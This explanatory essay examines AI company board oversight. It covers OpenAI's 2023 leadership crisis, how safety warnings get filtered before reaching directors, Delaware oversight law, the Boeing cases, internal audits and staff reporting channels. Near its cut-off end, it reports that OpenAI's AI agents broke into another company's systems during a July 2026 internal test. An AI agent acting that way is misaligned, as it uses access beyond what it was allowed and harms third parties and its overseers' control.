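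Sutskever had also been describing his complaints about Altman to the independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed these accusations in court on 11 May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

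Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear". In the deposition, Sutskever said he had considered dismissal the right response.

The directors voted on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a summary of evidence from the trial. They told Altman the next day. He testified that they said he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Altman warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and called it "a terrible way to execute it". The directors replied that it was too late to stop the announcement.

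### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the directors published their statement and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. He responded by resigning as president, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

Over the weekend, Altman discussed a possible return with board members. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not believe OpenAI was in them.

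The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger, and by his account the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first.

By Monday 20 November, the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow them. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

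The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only existing director with a guaranteed seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back.

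### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that directors learned about the launch on Twitter. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she repeated this under oath and added that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Particle News reported that Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, also criticised the lack of notice. Zilis is close to Musk and has worked for his company Neuralink, but her account matches Toner's.

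Taylor and Summers responded to Toner in The Economist in 2024. They didn't deny that the directors had heard nothing about ChatGPT before its release, but argued that it was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

This answer is reasonable on safety, since developers could already use the model and few people expected a simple chat window to become so popular. It is weaker on oversight, because ChatGPT made the model easy for anyone to use, and directors who first read about a product online can't ask beforehand how people might misuse it. OpenAI's management may not have seen the launch as a decision that directors needed to know about.

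Management did tell the board about GPT-4, a more important model. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), Toner recalled watching a demonstration of it in summer 2022, about nine months before its release. The directors had some early information about what OpenAI was building, but the chief executive largely decided what they saw.

### The startup fund

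Toner also alleged that Altman had failed to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said he had meanwhile "constantly" presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund until spring 2024, when OpenAI ended his ownership. OpenAI said that year that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, that it had always intended the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

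OpenAI's reply addresses whether Altman profited, but Toner complained that he hadn't told the directors. A fund's legal owner controls it even if the profits go to others, and an owner who also runs OpenAI could give the fund's companies early access to a model or better commercial terms. The directors could not watch for such favours if they didn't know about the connection. No public evidence suggests that Altman did this, and a brief disclosure would probably have settled the matter.

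Zilis raised a similar concern about a proposed deal between OpenAI and Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman was a major investor. After Altman returned as CEO, the new board strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy.

### What Altman said about safety processes

Toner's third allegation is the most relevant to safety decisions. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's "small number of formal safety processes", so the directors could hardly know how well those processes worked.

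OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran one of these processes through the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors and had no power over the chief executive's job. Toner said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). She also compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, since developers had no settled way to test whether a model was safe.

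The most detailed evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the joint safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). TokenFeed reported that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and its former general counsel, and then sent the model through the joint safety board anyway.

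Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but he knew about it only from Murati. He told lawyers in 2025 that he had never asked Kwon about it. He also didn't know whether the model had gone through the joint safety board. On whether Altman had opposed a review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described a more serious version in court, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. That is a good point about boards, but Molo's version conflicts with Murati's account that she sent the model for review. If she is right, Altman made a false statement that could have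 led OpenAI to skip a safety check, and she prevented that by asking a second person.

Murati's evidence also concerns what Altman told an executive. The public mostly has to rely on the directors' own testimony for what he told them about safety processes. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

Altman rejects the general charge. When Molo asked him in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he first said "I believe so" and then yes, according to Quartz (2026). Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is relevant to whether the new board could work with him, but it is weak evidence about his earlier conduct, because an executive who has just lost his job over candour has a strong reason to be open with the next directors.

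### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft reportedly released a test of GPT-4 in India before the model's public launch and without approval from the joint safety board. Windows Central, summarising a press investigation, wrote that Altman attended a meeting with the directors but did not mention the test. It also wrote that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", but it is unclear from this whether he disputed the India test or something else in the investigation.

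If the report is accurate, the India episode was the most serious of the four for safety, because members of the public used a new and more capable model before the agreed safety check. ChatGPT used a model that was already available, and GPT-4 Turbo did go through a review, according to Murati.

Altman's share of the blame is harder to judge. Microsoft ran the test, so it was primarily responsible for getting approval. The complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet, which is serious only if he knew that Microsoft had skipped the joint safety board. There is little public evidence about whether he knew.

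The joint safety board did not automatically report a missed review to OpenAI's directors, so the directors depended on someone choosing to tell them. A joint review should still make it easier for directors to learn about a problem, because two companies know about each release.

### How much could the directors rely on?

Each allegation has a possible innocent explanation. Management may have thought ChatGPT too minor to mention, lawyers may have chosen the fund's structure for convenience, and Altman may have misunderstood what a lawyer told him. The directors argued that so many such incidents could not all be accidents. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives.

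That reasoning is sound if the incidents are independent. Ten unconnected people who report the same behaviour are much more convincing than one person who reports ten incidents. Sutskever's memo was closer to the second case, since he got most or all of its screenshots from Murati. He passed on stories about Altman's dealings with several colleagues without asking those colleagues about them. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of these people, but he didn't know whether anyone had.

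Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand reports should lead to further investigation. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, but he did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman.

The directors had evidence that didn't come from Murati. They had not heard about ChatGPT in advance, and they had dealt with Altman themselves for years. Murati has since confirmed under oath that Altman did not always tell the truth and that he undermined her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony makes the directors' suspicions look better founded, but in November 2023 they had only their own experience and what she and Sutskever had given them privately.

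The independent directors weren't at OpenAI every day. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met, and he had little contact with her or Toner outside meetings. The independent directors had no staff of their own to check what Altman told them. When they began to doubt him, they turned to two executives who also had personal grievances against him. People with grievances may be telling the truth, but directors need some way to check what they say.

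Toner thinks many others had criticisms and kept quiet. In the 2025 interview she described people who had "bad things to say about this powerful person" but feared what would happen if they spoke up while he still held power. As a result, the directors heard from fewer people than they might have.

### What the law firm found

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings, only a few paragraphs long, and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. It did not release the full report, as O'Brien and Hadero noted at the time.

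WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors had led to the dismissal. It concluded that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, and for not warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer the board's concerns.

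These findings leave open whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman, since conduct that doesn't require dismissal may still justify it. WilmerHale also found that the directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons, so they did act because they thought Altman had not been candid. OpenAI's summary doesn't state whether they were right, or mention ChatGPT, the startup fund, the joint safety board or India.

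The finding about safety has caused particular confusion. Taylor and Summers used it against Toner and McCauley, who had written in The Economist that they stood by the dismissal. According to The Decoder, the two former directors had accused Altman of fostering a "toxic culture of lying". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the old board had never claimed to act on an immediate safety danger. He is right. Directors can believe that no current product is dangerous and still worry that they would not learn about a dangerous one in time.

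The new board had some reason to want a reassuring result. Its members got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened a crisis that had nearly destroyed the company. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. WilmerHale's criticism of the old board's process fits well with what witnesses said later, but outsiders can't check the lawyers' work on Altman's candour without the report.

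### What the board failed to explain

The directors told the public that Altman had not been candid but gave no examples. Toner said in 2025 that people outside the company decided within hours that the dispute was about safety versus progress, which she called "not at all connected to reality". She had tried to correct this in November 2023, after the board had agreed to rehire Altman and she had stepped down. She wrote on X that the dismissal was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down, according to Fortune (2023).

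Meanwhile, employees heard much more from Altman's side. McCauley testified that the directors had received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff about "an evil coup". Employees had to choose whether to believe a leader they knew or a one-sentence accusation from directors many of them had probably never met.

The directors may have had good reasons for saying so little. Specific accusations could have led Altman to sue and might have exposed Murati and Sutskever as the sources. Toner has said only that the explanation is long and complicated. But the directors could have given staff at least one example that didn't depend on a confidential source. They knew firsthand that they hadn't been told about ChatGPT before its release, and OpenAI had documents on who owned the startup fund.

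The directors consulted almost nobody before the vote, so they had no firm support when the news came out. Consulting widely might have alerted Altman and let him organise against them, as Sutskever feared. But a few discreet conversations with senior staff might have corrected Sutskever's expectation that employees would not "feel strongly either way".

The directors could have put Altman on leave, told employees that an outside law firm was examining specific concerns, and made their decision after hearing his reply. He would still have had time to campaign against them. But the board would have been asking employees to wait for an investigation, which is easier to accept than a sudden, unexplained dismissal. OpenAI did hire a law firm three weeks after the dismissal, under a different board.

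### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors might have failed even with better evidence. They had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep paying for computing.

OpenAI's employees held stakes in the commercial subsidiary, and many were about to sell some of them to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, the sale would not happen and the remaining stakes would lose most of their value. Employees could therefore have wanted Altman back even if they believed the directors' accusation.

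Normally, an employee who threatens to resign risks her salary and her shares. Microsoft reduced that risk by promising jobs to everyone who left OpenAI, which made the threat believable. The promise also made each employee's choice depend on everyone else's, because someone who stayed while most colleagues left would own shares in an almost empty company. Signing the letter was the safest choice for almost everybody, because if the threat worked, nobody would have to leave and the shares would keep their value.

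Employees therefore trusted Altman less than the number of signatures suggests. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to SarkariForms. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, also supported his return because she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart. She was in contact with him during the crisis about coming back. When he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

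Microsoft's offer also weakened the case for holding out. If most of the staff had moved there, Altman could have continued much of the same work at a company where OpenAI's nonprofit board had no authority, and the directors would have lost their influence over the people who knew how to build the models. This is the best argument for their decision to give way. The argument against it is that a board that always gives way to a threat of mass resignation no longer controls the company, and future chief executives will know this.

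Toner later argued that the more people who must accept a decision, the more obvious the misconduct has to be. Under OpenAI's rules, four directors had to be convinced. In practice, hundreds of employees and the company's largest investor also had to accept the decision, and they had seen almost none of the evidence. It may therefore be very hard to remove a chief executive whose conduct would worry a careful board but not shock everyone else.

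The dismissal led to some changes. By March 2024, the new board had set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and created more board committees. The hotline could help directors hear from people who are afraid to criticise a chief executive openly. OpenAI later gave a safety committee the power to halt a model's release, so that directors can do this without having to remove the chief executive.

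## Why is safety information filtered before it reaches a board?

OpenAI's former directors suspected that their chief executive was keeping things from them. But a board can miss a serious warning even at a company where nobody lies. Directors can read only a small part of what the staff know, so managers have to decide what to leave out. Even if each of those decisions is reasonable, the directors may approve a release they would have stopped if they had talked to the right engineer.

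### How a warning gets lost

In an invented example, a tester at an AI company tries 40 times to get a new model to help with a step in making a dangerous virus. The safeguards fail three times, and she suspects that a patient attacker would do better than she did. Her findings go to a team leader, then to the head of safety, then to the chief executive, who presents the release to the board.

The team leader has twenty other results to report, so he writes that the safeguards worked in over 92% of attempts. That is accurate, but it leaves out the tester's most important point, her suspicion about patient attackers.

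Something similar happened at Boeing. Directors read in compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent the company "Letters of Investigation". Shareholders later sued the directors over a safety failure, but they did not allege that the board knew exactly what the letters were about, according to the Delaware judge who decided the case (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

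Managers also tend to be optimistic about problems they are responsible for solving. In the example, the head of safety knows that engineers are building a better filter and expects it to be ready by launch, so she describes the problem as nearly solved, and may well believe it. Small adjustments like this compound. If the tester estimates a 9% chance of serious misuse and each of the three managers reduces the estimate by a third, it falls to 6%, then 4%, and the board sees about 2.7%.

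Chief executives strongly influence a board's agenda, especially if they also chair the board, as Musk and Zuckerberg do. A release may get ten minutes at the end of a long meeting about finances. The papers may arrive the night before, perhaps only because the tests finished late. Directors then have no time to consult a specialist, and asking for more time could delay a launch the company has already promised to customers.

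Even a director with plenty of time may not know what to ask. The 92% figure means little to someone who doesn't know how skilled the testers were or how long they tried. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and rely on the information management gives them. They conclude that directors need an independent ally inside the company.

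People also leave things out on purpose. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The warning might never get past the research lead. An executive may also omit a bad result because he expects the board to delay the release over it. Directors can rarely tell deliberate omission from ordinary summarising, since the paper they receive would look the same.

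### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) used an economic model to explain why a chief executive might withhold information from a board that both advises and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors can also monitor him more closely. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he has more reason to withhold information from it. They concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

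A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose that good advice is worth 2 to the chief executive and that being overruled is a loss of 10. Telling a friendly board about a problem raises the chance that it overrules him by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1. The advice is worth more than that, so he tells the board. Telling a strict board raises the chance by 40 points, an expected loss of 4, so he says nothing, even though the strict board would have made better use of the information.

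This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- The chief executive knows things that the directors can't find out for themselves.
- He can withhold them without being punished later.
- He values the directors' advice.
- The same directors both advise him and monitor him.

The assumption about advice is doubtful for safety decisions at AI companies. Directors who know little about biology can't give much useful advice on a biological weapons test. If their advice were worth only 0.5 in the example, the chief executive would tell neither board, and a friendly board would have no advantage.

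A board can change an executive's assumption that he can safely keep quiet. It could make silence riskier by requiring management to report certain test results and by dismissing executives who hide them. It could also make speaking up less risky by promising that an early warning will lead to a short review with a deadline instead of an indefinite delay.

Later work supports the idea that such promises matter. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) presents a model in which a friendly board is best if the chief executive knows much more than the directors and the board can't commit itself in advance. If it can commit, the best board in the model leans against the chief executive's bias.

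Adams and Ferreira also judge a board by what it does for shareholders. A friendly board that gives good commercial advice and rarely blocks anything could be best for shareholders but bad for people outside the company.

### The chance of danger when no warning arrives

Silence is weak evidence of safety if most warnings get lost before they reach the board, though directors may find it reassuring. Suppose that 10% of releases are unsafe, that staff always raise a warning about them, and that each of three managers in turn passes the warning on with probability 0.7. To keep the example simple, safe releases never cause a warning.

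A warning has to get past all three managers, so it reaches the board with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 are unsafe, and the board is warned about 34.3 of them on average. It hears nothing about the other 65.7 or the 900 safe ones, so when the board hears nothing, the chance that a release is unsafe is 65.7 ÷ (65.7 + 900), or 6.8%. That is only a little lower than the 10% the directors could have assumed before the meeting, even though each manager passes on most warnings.

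A second channel, such as a staff hotline, might pass on 70% of warnings independently of the managers. It would then miss 30% of the 65.7 dangers that the managers failed to report, or 19.7. If the board receives no warning from either channel, the chance of danger would be 19.7 ÷ (19.7 + 900), or 2.1%.

The second channel helps less if it tends to miss the same dangers as the first. Employees may be afraid to use the hotline in the same cases where their managers want to hide something. In the worst case, managers also suppress all 30 of the warnings that the hotline misses. The chance of danger after silence is then 30 ÷ 930, or 3.2%.

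A gap in the tests is harder to fix, because better reporting can't help with a danger that nobody in the company has noticed. Suppose the tests miss 20 of the 100 dangers. Even if the two channels work independently for the other 80, the chance of danger when no warning arrives is 3.8%. If both channels were perfect, it would still be 2.2%.

| Invented example, per 1,000 releases | Unsafe releases the board hears nothing about | Chance of danger if the board hears nothing |
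|---|---|---|
| Three managers in a row | 65.7 | 6.8% |
| Second channel added, fully independent | 19.7 | 2.1% |
| Second channel added, with as many shared misses as possible | 30 | 3.2% |
| Two independent channels, but the tests miss 20 dangers | 35.8 | 3.8% |
| Two perfect channels, but the tests miss 20 dangers | 20 | 2.2% |

The example leaves out false alarms, the main reason companies need some filtering. If staff also raised a warning about one safe release in five, a board that received every warning would get 280 per 1,000 releases, and 180 of them would be mistaken. Directors would soon stop reading them carefully, so managers do useful work when they investigate a concern and drop it if it proves wrong. But directors see only the warnings that get through, so they can't judge how well managers chose which ones to pass on.

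### The Delaware duty of oversight

Delaware courts have considered what directors must do to stay informed. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, but SpaceX is incorporated in Texas.

The duty of oversight goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors must make a good faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's compliance with the law, and must pay attention to that information. They breach this duty if they set up no system or consciously ignore the one they have. Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

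Such claims rarely got far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Three people died, and recalling all its products nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the shareholder who sued said that these reports never reached the board and that the board's minutes didn't mention them.

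Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue. It held that directors may lack good faith if they make no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation" (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). Food safety was clearly such an issue for a company that sold only ice cream. The court did not decide whether the directors had breached their duty, because the case had not reached trial.

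Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that before the crashes, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety and the directors did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that management had no fixed duty to report on safety, that the occasional updates it chose to send the board focused on production and business, and that there was no regular process for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors.

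In September 2021 the court allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, but not the one against the company's officers. The court said that for an aircraft maker, a good faith effort had to include a system through which the board itself regularly monitored safety, and that updates sent at management's discretion were not enough. It did not prescribe particular reports or require directors to prevent every accident. The directors argued in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had seen only a partial record. The parties settled two months after the ruling, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

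### A board that received many more reports

Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to change how its board oversaw safety. Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The whole board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. A chief safety officer presented to the board twice a year, and the company aimed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. Employees could report unsafe practices confidentially through a programme called Speak Up.

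On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal and nobody inspected the work, so no report to the board could have included the mistake.

Shareholders sued again, and this time Zurn, who had also written the 2021 ruling, dismissed the case. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with allegations based on routine reports to the board, and argued that nearly every report contained a warning. The defendants replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The directors knew that many workers were inexperienced, that a major supplier was delivering defective parts and that employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. According to a 2023 report,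 efforts to fix the certification problem had not yet brought meaningful improvement.

Zurn agreed that these were at most "yellow flags", and noted that management had described what it was doing about many of them. She worried that the shareholders' argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence against directors. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm that defended the directors, emphasise how much the court deferred to the board. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders can't bring the same claim again.

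The ruling is about whether directors should pay damages, so it doesn't establish that they oversaw safety well. Boeing's directors allegedly received too little safety information before the crashes. By 2023 they were receiving a great deal, but it was hard to tell which of the many problems would lead to an accident. The new committee made the board quicker to react. It met within a day of the blowout and planned for some of its members to join a factory inspection, which took place on 18 January.

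### Why directors are rarely liable

Delaware judges presume that directors acted in good faith. Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties, so even gross negligence isn't enough. Directors have usually met the standard if they tried to set up a reasonable reporting system and paid attention to it, even if the system worked badly.

A warning must also reach the directors, be clear enough that ignoring it suggests bad faith, and concern conduct similar to what caused the harm. At Boeing, reports about unapproved parts and loose debris in aircraft didn't count, because the shareholders had not connected either problem to the missing bolts.

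Shareholders also face an obstacle before the court considers damages. A board normally decides whether its company should sue anyone, including its own directors. Shareholders can take over that decision only if they allege specific facts suggesting that the directors can't judge the matter impartially, for example because most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. Shareholders need internal documents to do this, and those are least likely to exist where nobody wrote the warnings down.

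This gives directors an incentive to set up a safety committee and attend its meetings, but little legal reason to ask whether its reports are any good. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes passing serious warnings up to their superiors or the board. But shareholders must prove bad faith in claims against officers too.

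### Does the duty cover risks that break no law?

The duty of oversight mainly concerns illegal conduct. Delaware courts distinguish legal risk, where the company may be breaking a law or regulation, from business risk, where directors must weigh possible gains against possible losses. Judges don't want to decide with hindsight whether a lawful risk was worth taking. Zurn cites an earlier judge who wrote that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that would.

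The same earlier case, which Zurn also quotes, suggests how courts might treat the misuse of AI. It concerned crimes by outsiders against a company. If no law requires particular precautions, how hard a company works to prevent such crimes is a business decision. Directors could argue that the same applies when criminals use an AI model against other people. If no statute required safeguards against that misuse, a board that accepted a high risk might be acting recklessly towards the public without breaching this duty.

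Shareholders could counter that a model that caused a mass-casualty attack could bankrupt its developer, and that some rulings define a red flag as a sign that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". They could also cite *Marchand* to argue that safety is as critical to an AI company as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. But the companies in both cases, a food maker and an aircraft maker, were subject to detailed and long-standing safety regulations. The shareholders' argument would be much stronger if directors had ignored known breaches of a law on AI safety.

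The threat of an oversight suit therefore gives directors little reason to find out about lawful but dangerous releases, and directors who want this information will have to arrange to get it themselves.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors could check how well managers pass on warnings. For example, they could take 50 concerns that testers raised in the past year and find out how far each one got, who changed its wording and whether directors saw it before the release. The board would then have a real estimate of the share of warnings that get lost, in place of the made-up figure in the example above.

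*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. An audit of a model can detect dangerous abilities directly, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. A governance audit covers matters such as release approvals, the escalation of concerns and who can override a safety check, and it is the kind that would examine how safety information is filtered before it reaches the board. It costs less and disrupts less work, and it stays valid for longer because a company changes its decision rules less often than its models.

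AI companies seem to make little use of such audits. They hire outside organisations to test particular abilities of their models, and they obtain certificates for information security. But in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues saw "little evidence" that companies were getting independent assurance on company-wide governance or on compliance with safety frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the largest risks and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can decide whether to use internal auditors for this.

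Every company listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have internal auditors, though some newly listed companies get a year to comply, according to *Audit Committee Guide* (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026). The rule doesn't cover Alphabet and Meta, which are listed on Nasdaq. It requires auditors to assess risk management and internal controls in general, so they could probably satisfy it without ever looking at a test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon.

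Management can also influence the auditors. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) warns that senior managers can capture internal audit, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. Auditors are usually employees, who may worry about their careers. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend that the board's audit committee have the final say on who becomes senior auditor and help review that person's performance and pay.

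A company could also release three models between annual audits, since Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take up more of the safety staff's time. Auditors also need access to test results, logs and staff, which increases the risk of leaks. A company can limit this risk by letting auditors examine sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time. But if management decides what they may see, it can hide a problem from them just as it could from the board.

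### A safety officer who meets directors alone

When a safety officer reports directly to the board, warnings pass through fewer people. In the earlier example, reducing the number from three to one raises the chance that a warning reaches the board from 34% to 70%. If the board hears no warning, the chance that there is danger anyway is then 3.2% instead of 6.8%.

The safety officer should meet the directors without other executives in the room, because an officer who thinks the chief executive is wrong about a release will find it hard to say so in front of him. Private meetings help less if the chief executive can dismiss the officer the next day, so the board should have to approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, by contrast, answers to the Chief AI Officer. Boeing's safety organisation reports to both the company's chief engineer and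 the board's safety committee, which gives directors direct contact with it without cutting it off from the engineers.

Safety officers can filter information too, because they rely on their own staff and may be optimistic about safeguards they designed. Adams and Ferreira's argument also applies to the officer's colleagues, who may stop sharing their worries if they think the officer will take every one straight to the board. The officer could reduce this risk by telling them in advance which kinds of findings must go to the directors and which can stay within the team.

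### Reporting channels for staff

A reporting channel lets an employee bypass every manager who might withhold a warning. OpenAI's anonymous hotline can do this. Meta's channel does it less well, because the two executives who decide on releases also receive the reports.

Boeing's experience suggests that directors should be careful with statistics about such channels. In December 2023, its safety committee learned that employees had made fewer Speak Up reports than the year before. The factories may have had fewer problems, or employees may have trusted the programme less. In their lawsuit, the shareholders described several cases of alleged retaliation against whistleblowers, but Zurn noted that they had not alleged that the board knew about the retaliation.

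What the board sees depends heavily on who reads employees' messages first. If the legal department sorts them, it may pass on those that could lead to a lawsuit and set aside a vague worry about a model's behaviour. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board, independent of management, could receive such reports and take them to the directors. They add that this works only if employees know about the channel and trust it, and that a badly run one could easily make matters worse. Laws against retaliation can give employees more confidence, and directors can also help by reading a random sample of the original messages.

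### Advisers and written dissent

Directors who can't judge a technical paper could hire someone who can. Accounting offers a precedent, since a listed company's audit committee chooses the outside auditor. Lipton and colleagues advise committees to make clear that they, not the managers, are the auditor's client. They also suggest comparing the fee with what similar companies pay, because a low one may mean the auditor isn't doing enough work. A board could hire specialists in biology or cybersecurity on the same terms, as SpaceX's audit committee could in principle already do.

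Advisers who read only management's papers miss the same problems that management does. They are more useful if they can run their own tests, ask for raw results and talk to the people who produced them. Evaluators embedded in the company would depend less on what managers choose to show them. Advisers may also have conflicts of interest. Few people have the necessary skills, and those who hope to work for the company later may not want a reputation for blocking releases.

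A less expensive option is written dissent. A company could require every release paper to include staff objections, in their own words, with a reply from management. In the invented example, the tester could have told the directors in two sentences what the 92% figure left out. A reply also gives managers a chance to correct a mistaken objection, a chance Altman did not get when Sutskever sent his memo privately to OpenAI's independent directors.

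Lawyers may resist this, because shareholders can demand a company's internal documents before they sue, as Boeing's did. Lipton and colleagues advise companies to put only what is necessary into committee charters and procedures, because failing to carry out a required review may count as evidence of carelessness. The 2026 Boeing ruling should make directors less afraid of detailed reports. But a clear written warning about illegal conduct could still be used against directors who ignored it, which is partly why they would pay attention to it.

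Managers can filter dissent by deciding whom to ask. If a release paper records no objections, everyone may have agreed, or someone who disagreed may never have seen the draft. Directors can check by choosing a few testers from the staff list themselves and asking each one, without a manager present, what they would have written.

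## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to halt a release. Its chair has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay and that nobody resisted. The committee's control over what happens before a release is much less certain. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

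### From adviser to veto holder

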